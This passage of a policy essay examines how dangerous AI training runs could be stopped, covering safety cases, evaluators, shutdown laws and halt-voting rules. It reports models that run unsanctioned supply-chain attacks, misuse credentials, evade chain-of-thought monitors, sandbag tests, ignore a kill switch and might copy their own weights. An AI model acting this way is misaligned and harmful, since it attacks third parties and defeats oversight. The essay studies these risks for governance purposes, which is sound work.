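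The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not have covered the worked example. By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI depends mostly on isolation and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

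OpenAI's leaders now want similar rules for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they propose that companies prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. At the first level, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI's leaders leave open who would enforce this and what role governments would have.

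### What test results can show

Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by most of OpenAI's own measures. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that misaligned outcomes on one test of computer use fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. OpenAI also ran both models on 54,218 simulated coding tasks like those its staff assign. Monitors flagged Astra 34 times for more severe misbehaviour and Sol 73 times, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a login credential and used it to read staff messages.

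These results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on such tasks, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600, so a million similar tasks would produce roughly 630 flags. Even with no flags, OpenAI could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about one in 18,000. That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in the simulation as in real use.

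On 28 September UK AISI reported a less favourable comparison from outside testing, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks involve tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

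Nobody had asked for these attacks, which makes the result hard to dismiss. But OpenAI's hacking filters were switched off, so 29.2% is not the rate to expect from the public product. The figure also depends on skill as well as willingness, so if Sol tried just as often but failed more, it would score lower without being better aligned. The British and American results come from different situations and don't contradict each other, but an official who had seen only one set could reach the opposite conclusion from one who had seen only the other.

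Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, and it found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI's system card also names evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, as a limit on what the alignment results can establish.

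The trend may continue. In late November, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cited an Axios report that some unreleased models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. The sources were anonymous and nobody has published the underlying tests, so the report is mainly a reason to look for better evidence.

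In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says that the case for trusting the models of the time "almost works". He was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out that something in the context might, in rare cases, throw a model off its normal character. Anthropic had sketched several earlier safety cases in 2024, and judged that none of them fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

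A bad test result can therefore be stronger evidence than a good one. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive about its own actions than Astra and more willing to go ahead without permission. Those results were enough to justify withholding the model, but good results would have left open whether it had recognised the tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

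Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, which a tester can't learn by questioning the model. According to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September placing an independent evaluator inside every frontier company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea and pledged that OpenAI would match it.

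Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they conceal. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report, needs approval to publish.

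OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible choices but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. A dispute in October had already raised doubts about how freely staff could speak to outsiders. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, which, if true, could deprive the evaluators of one of their best sources.

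The independence of evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic believes that evaluators should not hold shares in or depend on the company they assess, but it pays one of them, Accenture, directly. The two firms also have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, though it could still lose business over a harsh report. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant dealings with the company they assess.

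Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on the outcome. This would fit well with safety cases. In the worked example, evaluators could check whether the monitors covered all two thousand engineers, and search the records of real work for attempts the monitors had missed. The search would directly test the weakest premise, although it would not find an attempt that left no trace in the records.

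The evaluators' right to publish may matter most to coalition members who can't test the host's models themselves. Scientists in Tokyo can read a METR report without an American export licence. They would still depend on evaluators the company had chosen, and any redaction might hide the detail needed to decide on a halt.

### The same evidence and different decisions

Allies could interpret the same evidence correctly and still disagree about a halt. Suppose an aligned model passes an alignment test 95% of the time, and a misaligned model passes 60% of the time because it often recognises the test. Before a model takes the test, one government thinks there is a 10% chance that it is misaligned, and another thinks 1%. If the model passes, Bayes' rule lowers these estimates to 6.6% and 0.6%. If both governments tolerate a risk of 1%, the first should vote to halt and the second to continue.

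A better test would bring the two governments' estimates closer together. If a misaligned model passed only 5% of the time, the estimates would fall to 0.6% and 0.05%, and both governments could accept the model. Research on tests that models can't recognise would therefore make the coalition easier to run as well as safer.

Governments that agree on the risk may still tolerate different amounts of it. For nuclear power, Hastings-Woodhouse cites the American requirement that a reactor design keep the expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, and Anthropic's 2024 sketches deliberately left the target blank. The country hosting the company may accept more risk than its allies because it receives more of the revenue. A member that fears the outside rival will also weigh the danger of halting. If it believes that a three-month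 halt would add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe caused by that rival, it could rationally accept a risk of almost 2% from its own side's model.

### Who estimates the risk

A director who must finish a model by autumn under a risk limit of 1% may think the real figure is 2%. She can admit that the project has to stop, or she can revisit her assumptions, perhaps sincerely, until the estimate reaches 0.9%. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a risk-monitoring team, rather than the director, calculate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. This team would be separate from the people who manage the risks. The director, or the board above her, could still decide to continue, but the higher estimate would be on record.

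Separating the job of estimating risk from the job of deciding whether to halt would be particularly useful to a coalition. Members could apply their own limits to a shared estimate, so they would know whether they disagreed about the model or about how much risk to accept. OpenAI's guidelines only partly separate these roles. The dissent report contains an independent view of the risk, but the executives who judge the safety case also decide whether the run goes ahead.

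The usual objection to a separate team is that it slows communication. Engineers who work with a model every day notice changes first, and the separate team may not hear about them until a week later. By the time it produces an estimate, the developer may have trained the model further. The people who use the estimate can also receive it without its caveats.

Part of this delay is avoidable. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. She proposes sending reports of dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors, so the leaders wouldn't have to wait for an estimate before acting. She would also require staff to report a capability well before it reached the level that triggers a halt. That would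 give the estimators some time, though a sudden jump in capability could use it up.

Separation doesn't make the estimate more precise. An honest team might conclude that the risk in the worked example lies anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, and a director with a limit of 1% could choose whichever end she preferred. The coalition would have to decide beforehand which end to use. If the burden of proof is on those who want to proceed, it should use the upper end. That is above the limit, so the company could not give its engineers the model until it had better evidence.

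## How a dangerous training run is stopped, and who gives the order

When a risk estimate exceeds the agreed limit, someone with authority over the computers still has to order the training run stopped. Today that person nearly always works for the company training the model.

### Who can stop a run today

The engineers running a job can usually end it with a few commands, but they may not have permission. An engineer who stops an expensive run on her own judgement could lose her job, and American safety law would give her little protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites *Whirlpool v. Marshall*, a 1980 Supreme Court case that established that workers may refuse a task if they reasonably fear serious injury or death. That right covers only a worker's own labour, so the engineer could refuse to work on a dangerous run, but her colleagues could continue it.

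Executives can order a halt at any time, and so can the board of directors, which can overrule management in an ordinary company. The board is likely to act more slowly, because most of what it knows about a run comes from the executives who want to finish it.

The developers that signed the Paris Declaration promised to be able to shut down their models during training and internal use. The text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs limits this promise to operations "within their control", so it does not cover stolen weights or a copy that a customer runs on its own machines.

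Among public bodies, the European Commission has the clearest powers. It can order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or recall a model, but the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore has little power to stop the first training run of a new model, even in a data centre in France. If a model is already on sale, the Commission could argue that stopping further training is a way of reducing the risk, but the developer would probably challenge that argument in court.

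South Korea's science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a breach of the AI Basic Act, but this would help only if the dangerous run broke one of the Act's rules. The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have no law written to stop such a run. They might be able to apply general emergency powers to a data centre on their own soil, but most frontier runs take place in the United States.

### What the US government can order

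Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI development. Officials who want to stop a company therefore have to adapt laws written for other purposes.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its letter relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog disputes the legal theory, partly because the letter targeted the models themselves rather than any particular output a foreigner might receive.

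The letter worked as a way to stop something quickly. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish it. But the letter restricted access by foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could have continued training both models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for when to use it.

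The Korean War-era Defense Production Act might let the government stop a training run. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic for the opposite purpose, to make the company supply its model on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government can put its own orders at the front of a company's queue, which it does regularly, and can make companies accept contracts. It can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the President thinks necessary for national defence, though Presidents have barely used this power since the 1950s.

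The President could try to stop a training run by allocating the data centre to other work, though the act does not mention halting one. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading would let the government take so much computing power that frontier runs outside its own project became impossible. She adds that lawyers contest whether this would work without Congress or the courts. Judges have been sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague wording. But disobeying an order under the act is a crime, so a company would probably comply first and then ask a court to suspend the order. That can take days, which might give the government the time it needs in an emergency.

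When Rozenshtein wrote, the Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was still invoking it in October to raise fuel production.

### Proposed shutdown laws

Several proposals would create a shutdown power. Klaassen and Frazier warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Three proposals from 2026 differ on these questions.

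| Proposal | Who gives the order | When | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Largely not; it covers systems offered to third parties |
| California expert panel's recommendations | State officials | A company fails to contain a dangerous system | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A federal judge, on evidence from the Commerce Department | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No; it covers release |

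The House bill would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill was still in committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the attack that prompted it, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test, using a model the company had not released.

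The California panel's proposal comes closest to giving a government power over training. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state would step in only when a company refused to act. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies would have to prepare shutdown procedures that include stopping training, and an order would stay in force while they appealed. Outside experts would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The legislature has not yet enacted these recommendations.

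Anthropic's draft bill adds a judge, who would protect companies from a hasty or political order. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the draft would also bar every other federal agency from stopping a release. A hearing is reasonable when a launch can wait a week, but it would be too slow if a model were already attacking someone's computers.

### A halt procedure for a government project

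Hastings-Woodhouse has worked out a procedure for a different setting, in which the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its control. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. She argues that one advantage is that a single project can apply one set of danger thresholds without the risk that a less careful American company will overtake it.

In her preferred version, any member of the technical staff, however junior, can request a halt to a run if they suspect an extreme and imminent risk, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment or becoming persuasive enough to manipulate its overseers. They take the request to a point of contact, the only other person needed to stop the run. Senior staff take turns in this post and have no dealings with the model while on duty, so that it cannot talk them out of stopping the run.

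The longer the halt lasts, the more senior the approval it needs. The board decides whether to extend the halt or resume training, and it may let training resume only after the technical team has presented a safety case. The President can also order an immediate halt, perhaps because a rival state has threatened war over the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would cut the data centres off from outside networks for security. This rules out a remote switch, so the President too would have to act through the point of contact.

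The idea that a junior worker can stop everything comes from industry. At Toyota, anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a fault. Many construction and manufacturing firms have "stop-work authority" programmes that let employees refuse unsafe work without fear of punishment. After several fatal crashes in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew members to speak up to their captains. These precedents support the principle, but a misaligned model is much harder to recognise than a badly fitted car door, and the engineer may have only a strange line in a log as evidence.

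Emergency halts depend on somebody noticing a problem, so Hastings-Woodhouse adds four checkpoints at which work stops by default:

1. before pre-training, once the plans are final
2. after pre-training, before the later training that shapes the model's behaviour
3. before internal deployment, which the board may approve for some purposes and not others
4. before the model receives wider permissions, such as access to new systems, data or computing power

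At each checkpoint, the technical team presents a safety case, and the project can continue only if a supermajority of the board agrees. In the earlier hypothetical, the company would have needed the third approval before it gave its new model to two thousand engineers. But unless the model's permissions change, there is no checkpoint between the start of later training and internal deployment. Reinforcement learning happens in that gap, and the model that broke into Australia's Medicare server was working on a training task. During this stage, safety would depend mostly on the emergency halt.

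### The board

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a civilian-led board of technical experts who can judge a safety case for themselves. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power, and using a model inside the project for specified kinds of research. Others would decide how to use the technology against rivals and whether to negotiate with them.

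Her design would give the AI board the expertise of one American nuclear body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and the authority of another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The first oversees nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable people. The Department of Energy must respond to this safety board's recommendations but may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear power plants, also has five members and can make binding rules.

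Finding the experts would be harder than in nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a good publication record in machine learning as proof that someone can assess catastrophic risk. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had never heard of some basic ideas in the field. Those who knew the ideas tended to see the risks differently, so critics could accuse a board of specialists of prejudging the risks.

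### One alarm, hour by hour

Hastings-Woodhouse gives only a few example timings. In the table, all other times and all the events are invented.

| Time | What happens | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | An engineer sees the model trying to send data out through a connection it should not have. She calls the point of contact. | Invented |
| 02:20 | The point of contact stops the run. | Invented |
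| 03:20 | The engineer's written reasons have reached the compliance and risk-monitoring teams, and a senior manager has approved a longer halt. | Hastings-Woodhouse: within the hour |
| 08:00 | The teams find the concern credible. The board and a senior official in the executive branch have been alerted. | Hastings-Woodhouse: several more hours; exact time invented |
| Day 3 | Staff trace the behaviour to a badly designed training task. | Invented |
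| Day 12 | The team presents a safety case, and four of the five board members vote to resume. | Invented; Hastings-Woodhouse gives no fraction for a supermajority |

The first ten minutes could matter more than the following twelve days. Suppose the model was copying its own weights, two terabytes in all, over a connection that carried ten gigabits a second. A full copy would take about 27 minutes. If the copying began at 02:10, the halt would interrupt it. If the engineer noticed half an hour late, the copy would already be finished and the halt would stop only the training. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that some losses of control might unfold within minutes, so she favours letting junior staff act before anyone reviews their reasons.

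She says pausing a single run is technically simple. That is probably right for the training program itself, but agents the model has started elsewhere may keep running. Tom's Hardware mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before staff stopped it manually. An air gap would reduce this danger if it has no hole like the one in the example.

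By the third day, the team would be tempted to fix the training task and restart. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a hasty repair can reinforce the bad behaviour. For instance, penalising the model each time a monitor caught it sending data might teach it to avoid the monitor. The nine days before the vote would give other staff time to check for that.

### Where the procedure could fail

A short halt for a false alarm would be relatively cheap. A run can usually restart from a recently saved copy, so an hour's halt costs little more than an hour of computing. For the run described earlier, which needed 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days, that is about $58,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. One such alarm every week would use up about 0.6% of the schedule. The twelve-day halt would use up 12%, which would matter to a project in a close race. Frequent alarms may also lead reviewers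 to approve restarts without reading the reports.

The power to pause a run could also help a saboteur, such as a foreign agent on the staff. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that any pause longer than an hour needs senior approval, which limits the damage one person can do. The written justification would also expose anyone who repeatedly raised baseless alarms. She also suggests an alternative in which staff could only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would review quickly, but this would lose the speed that justified the rule. She is perhaps not worried enough about a saboteur whose job is to carry out the halt. If only one person can do so, that person could ignore a genuine alarm, so the post needs at least a deputy.

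An honest engineer has more to fear from her managers. For staff who disagree with a decision, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel hears the case and the employee can appeal. A representative could speak for the employee and keep her name secret. But an engineer who calls for an emergency halt is unlikely to stay anonymous, since the point of contact knows who called and only a few people may be on shift. She would depend on legal protection, which has gaps. Contractors have to show "a substantial and specific danger", which is difficult when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

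A board could follow every rule and still approve too much because its members want the project to win. The limit of three members per party guards against partisanship, but it would not counter a wish to beat China that both parties share. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of a rival could affect members' tolerance for risk without their noticing. Her main defences are the separate risk estimate and a rule that people who build the models should not also report on the rival's progress, since they could exaggerate it. The supermajority also helps, because if restarting takes four votes out of five, two doubters can keep a run stopped. None of these measures establishes what evidence should lead the board to give up the race altogether. Barnett and Scher include among their open questions how a US national project could recognise that its strategy is too dangerous.

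Finally, the President may want to continue after the board has ordered a halt. Under this design, the President can stop a run but can't restart one. If Congress wrote that into law, restarting without the board's approval would be illegal. The weak point is that the President might be able to replace members who oppose restarting, one at a time. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said the President had given no cause. The Senate would have to confirm any replacements, which would slow the process, and the run should stay stopped in the meantime. But the people guarding the data centre would work for the executive branch, and few officials would refuse the President in the middle of a race.

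### When the project belongs to several states

An act of Congress cannot bind a data centre in Canada or Japan. A coalition's board would need a treaty to give it authority, and each state that hosted part of the project would need a domestic law making the board's halt orders binding there. Otherwise a local court or minister could let the work go on. The members would also have to decide who takes over the President's role in appointing the board and ordering halts, including how states would vote and whether any could veto a decision.

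If several isolated sites were training parts of the same model, each would need its own point of contact and a secure way to tell the others to stop. That person should answer to the coalition, because an official whose career depends on the host government might hesitate to act against it. Foreign engineers would need guaranteed access to the logs, because they cannot raise an alarm about a model they cannot see, and the June letter initially restricted Anthropic's own foreign staff. They would also need the same protection from dismissal wherever they worked, including dismissal by their home government if it had sent them.

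In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a long pause, the United States would tell China that it had stopped and, ideally, share evidence of the danger. The other members of a coalition would expect to hear before China did, and they would want proof that the chips were idle. An air-gapped site cannot send them a live signal, so they would need their own staff in the building.

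## Dividing the power to halt among member states

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would let allied governments stop a joint project by voting or by switching off its data centres. The voting rules would leave the decision mostly to the United States, but any of the nine founders could switch off data centres on its own.

### Votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Under the plan that Forethought published, the United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity.

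Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, but major decisions need two-thirds. The draft treaty lists nine major decisions, including which company builds the models, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and how to enforce the project's own agreements. Starting or stopping a training run is not on the list, so the United States could apparently decide that alone. The same seems to apply to allowing a member to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project. The United States could therefore approve its own outside run, although it would still have to let overseers verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

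The allies would have some influence because another clause requires two-thirds of the votes to adopt a responsible scaling policy. Such a policy sets out the safeguards a developer needs before it moves to a more capable model. The allies could withhold their votes until the policy required a halt after certain test results. But enforcement also needs two-thirds of the votes, so if the United States denied that the results required a halt, it could block enforcement with its 52%.

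Even the two-thirds rule might not constrain the United States. Shares held by companies carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points of voting equity, or 67.5%. If the countries in good standing also had no vote, because they are not members, it would hold 52 of 67, or 78%. Both figures are above two-thirds, so the United States could make every major decision alone. It would also start out in this position, before any of the 23% was sold, unless the treaty counted unsold shares in the total. To bring the US share below two-thirds, other countries would have to buy more than one of the 23 points in the first case and more than eleven in the second.

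A small founder might not even have a seat on the board, because a seat requires more than 1% of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2%.

MacAskill's main text guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. The United States would therefore need five allies to pass one, and any four founders could block it. The draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The omission may be a mistake in an unfinished document, but the allies' veto depends on the rule.

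The original Intelsat had a sturdier rule. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in 1964 and that its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5%, which it could not get without some European votes. For some decisions, including launches, budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

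A rule of this kind would suit a coalition better than a plain two-thirds majority, because the United States would still need votes from another member however many shares companies bought. Intelsat's list of important decisions also included launches, and the nearest equivalent here is a training run.

American dominance of Intelsat was temporary. The United States had agreed to renegotiate, and from 1973 the new terms capped its vote at 40%. MacAskill's draft also provides for new terms, by 2045 or five years after AGI is developed, whichever comes first. By then, the training runs that most needed a halt might already be over, and a country with AGI on its soil would have less reason to give up votes than the United States had in 1973.

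### How many members it should take to stop a run

Suppose, for illustration, that nine members each examine a model at a checkpoint. Each has a 0.6 probability of noticing the danger if the model is dangerous and a 0.05 probability of raising a false alarm if it is safe. If members judge independently, the chance that at least one notices a real danger is 1 − 0.4⁹, or 99.97%, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The binomial formula gives the corresponding chances for rules that require more than one objector.

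| Who can stop the run | Dangerous model stopped | Safe model stopped | Dangerous model stopped, evidence partly shared | Safe model stopped, evidence partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular member | 60% | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Any one member | 99.97% | 37% | 80% | 21% |
| Any three | 97% | 0.8% | 79% | 2.9% |
| Any four | 90% | 0.06% | 75% | 2.5% |
| A majority of five | 73% | 0.003% | 67% | 2.5% |

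In the first row, the United States decides alone and would miss a real danger 40% of the time. A majority of the nine does better but still lets through more than a quarter of dangerous models, because five governments have to notice the same problem. Letting any one member stop the run catches almost every dangerous model, but a coalition in a race would probably not accept the number of needless halts. Under this rule, with four checkpoints as in Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure, a safe model would have an 84% chance of being halted at least once.

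Requiring three objectors to force a halt would be a good compromise. It would catch nearly all the dangers, and the same safe model would have only about a 3% chance of being halted needlessly over four checkpoints. The four-objector row corresponds to MacAskill's safeguard, if the treaty restored it and applied it to training runs.

A single objection stops the run under both unanimous consent and a one-member halt, but the two rules differ when a government does nothing. Under a one-member halt, the run continues until somebody objects, so a ministry that has not read the evidence is in effect voting to carry on. If proceeding requires nine signatures, the same ministry holds up the project. Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of failing to answer in time. Even if every member would approve a safe model, it would get all nine signatures on schedule only 39% of the time.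 Such a strong burden of proof might be reasonable before the first use of a far more capable model, but it would be hard to sustain at every checkpoint.

All of these results assume that members judge independently, which allies often would not. Nine governments reading the same tests of the same model will tend to miss the same things. If they all rely on one report and it overlooks the danger, nobody will object, so the model won't be halted whether the rule requires one objector or five. The last two columns of the table assume that, half the time, all nine members adopt the conclusion of a single shared analysis, which is as reliable as any one member. Under that assumption, a one-member halt catches 80% of dangerous models instead of nearly all, and the majority rule produces many more false alarms than it does when members judge independently.

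Allies gain more from separate evidence than from extra votes. A British team that chooses its own tests and a Japanese team with access to the raw logs would add more protection than seven governments that receive only the host's summary. The votes may also not be independent, because a member that relies on American troops may hesitate to object even when its own scientists are worried.

The model also assumes that members object only because they believe the AI model is dangerous. A government might instead halt a run to obtain a larger share of the contracts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a similar problem for AI chips with built-in rules that states can change by majority or supermajority vote. It warns that a controlling group could throttle the chips or models that one state mainly uses, either over a political disagreement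 or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Major states would therefore have a strong incentive to demand a veto over new rules. If a halt order counted as a new rule, the state hosting the dangerous run could veto that too.

### Letting a technical body act first

Governments could avoid some of these delays by letting scientists stop a run before any vote. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, whose staff could abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities. They would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving those safe. Without that proof, they would stop and wait for new evidence. A coalition under pressure would probably argue over whether a proof was good enough, and the paper does not set out how member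 states would vote on that question.

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) adds an emergency system for MAGIC. Government regulators would monitor frontier development, raise an alarm when risks passed an agreed threshold, and then halt development or withdraw a model from use. They would also hold drills to measure how long it took to stop a training run. A coalition could use these drills to test its voting rules as well as its equipment. If nine governments needed two days to approve a halt, and a model could copy its weights in half an hour, the members would know that someone had to act before the vote.

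The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more specific about who decides. Initially, only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side could refuse. A technical body would then monitor the run and could order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour.

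Under the table's assumptions, two inspectors who must both approve would stop 84% of dangerous runs and about 10% of safe ones. They might also be more independent than nine allies, because neither government would trust the other's tests.

Once a run has started, the technical body can stop it without permission. The United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, and that power appears to cover pause orders. Either government could therefore cancel a pause when its own project was under suspicion. The order of events still favours safety, because the run stops first and a government that wants to restart it has to overrule the scientists and take responsibility for that. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can similarly change the computing thresholds immediately when the need is urgent, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

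An earlier version of the draft gave no state a veto. According to *Article III*, a council of fifteen would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, each with one vote. They would seek consensus on the technical body's proposals for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those voting. Ten members would make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Scher and colleagues explain that the later council is narrower partly because any agreement needs the United States and China, and partly because fewer parties can agree to a change faster. A coalition without China would have only one member powerful enough to insist on a similar veto.

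Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of AI institutes the power to pause development. The network would audit models, security and company governance. The present network has no such authority, but its members already have some of the scientists it would need.

Allies could make a halt easy to start but harder to extend. For example, any member or the technical body might stop a run for three days, and three members might extend the halt to thirty. If the nine members judged independently, as in the table, their false alarms would delay a safe run by about 1.3 days per checkpoint on average. A dangerous run would almost certainly stop for three days, and would stay stopped for the full thirty 97% of the time. Resuming after that could require a safety case and the agreement of six founders. If a simple majority of equity were enough to resume, the United States alone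 could end a halt on its first day.

### Britain's right of consent

Allies have given each other a veto over a dangerous technology before. Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb early in the Second World War but could not afford to build one alone, and it wanted a full part in the American project. On 19 August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which committed each country never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". Neither would share information about it with third parties unless both agreed. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the cooperation.

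Britain's right covered use of the weapon. It did not let Britain stop the Americans from building or testing one, and the Manhattan Project did not need British approval to continue after Germany's defeat.

Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan on 4 July 1945, when Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson stated his government's agreement at a meeting of the committee in Washington. Churchill had approved this a few days earlier without a debate in the full cabinet. The first test took place on 16 July, so Britain had consented before anyone knew whether the bomb worked or how powerful it was. American leaders respected the procedure, but they were asking an ally that wanted the same thing, so we don't know what they would have done if Britain had refused.

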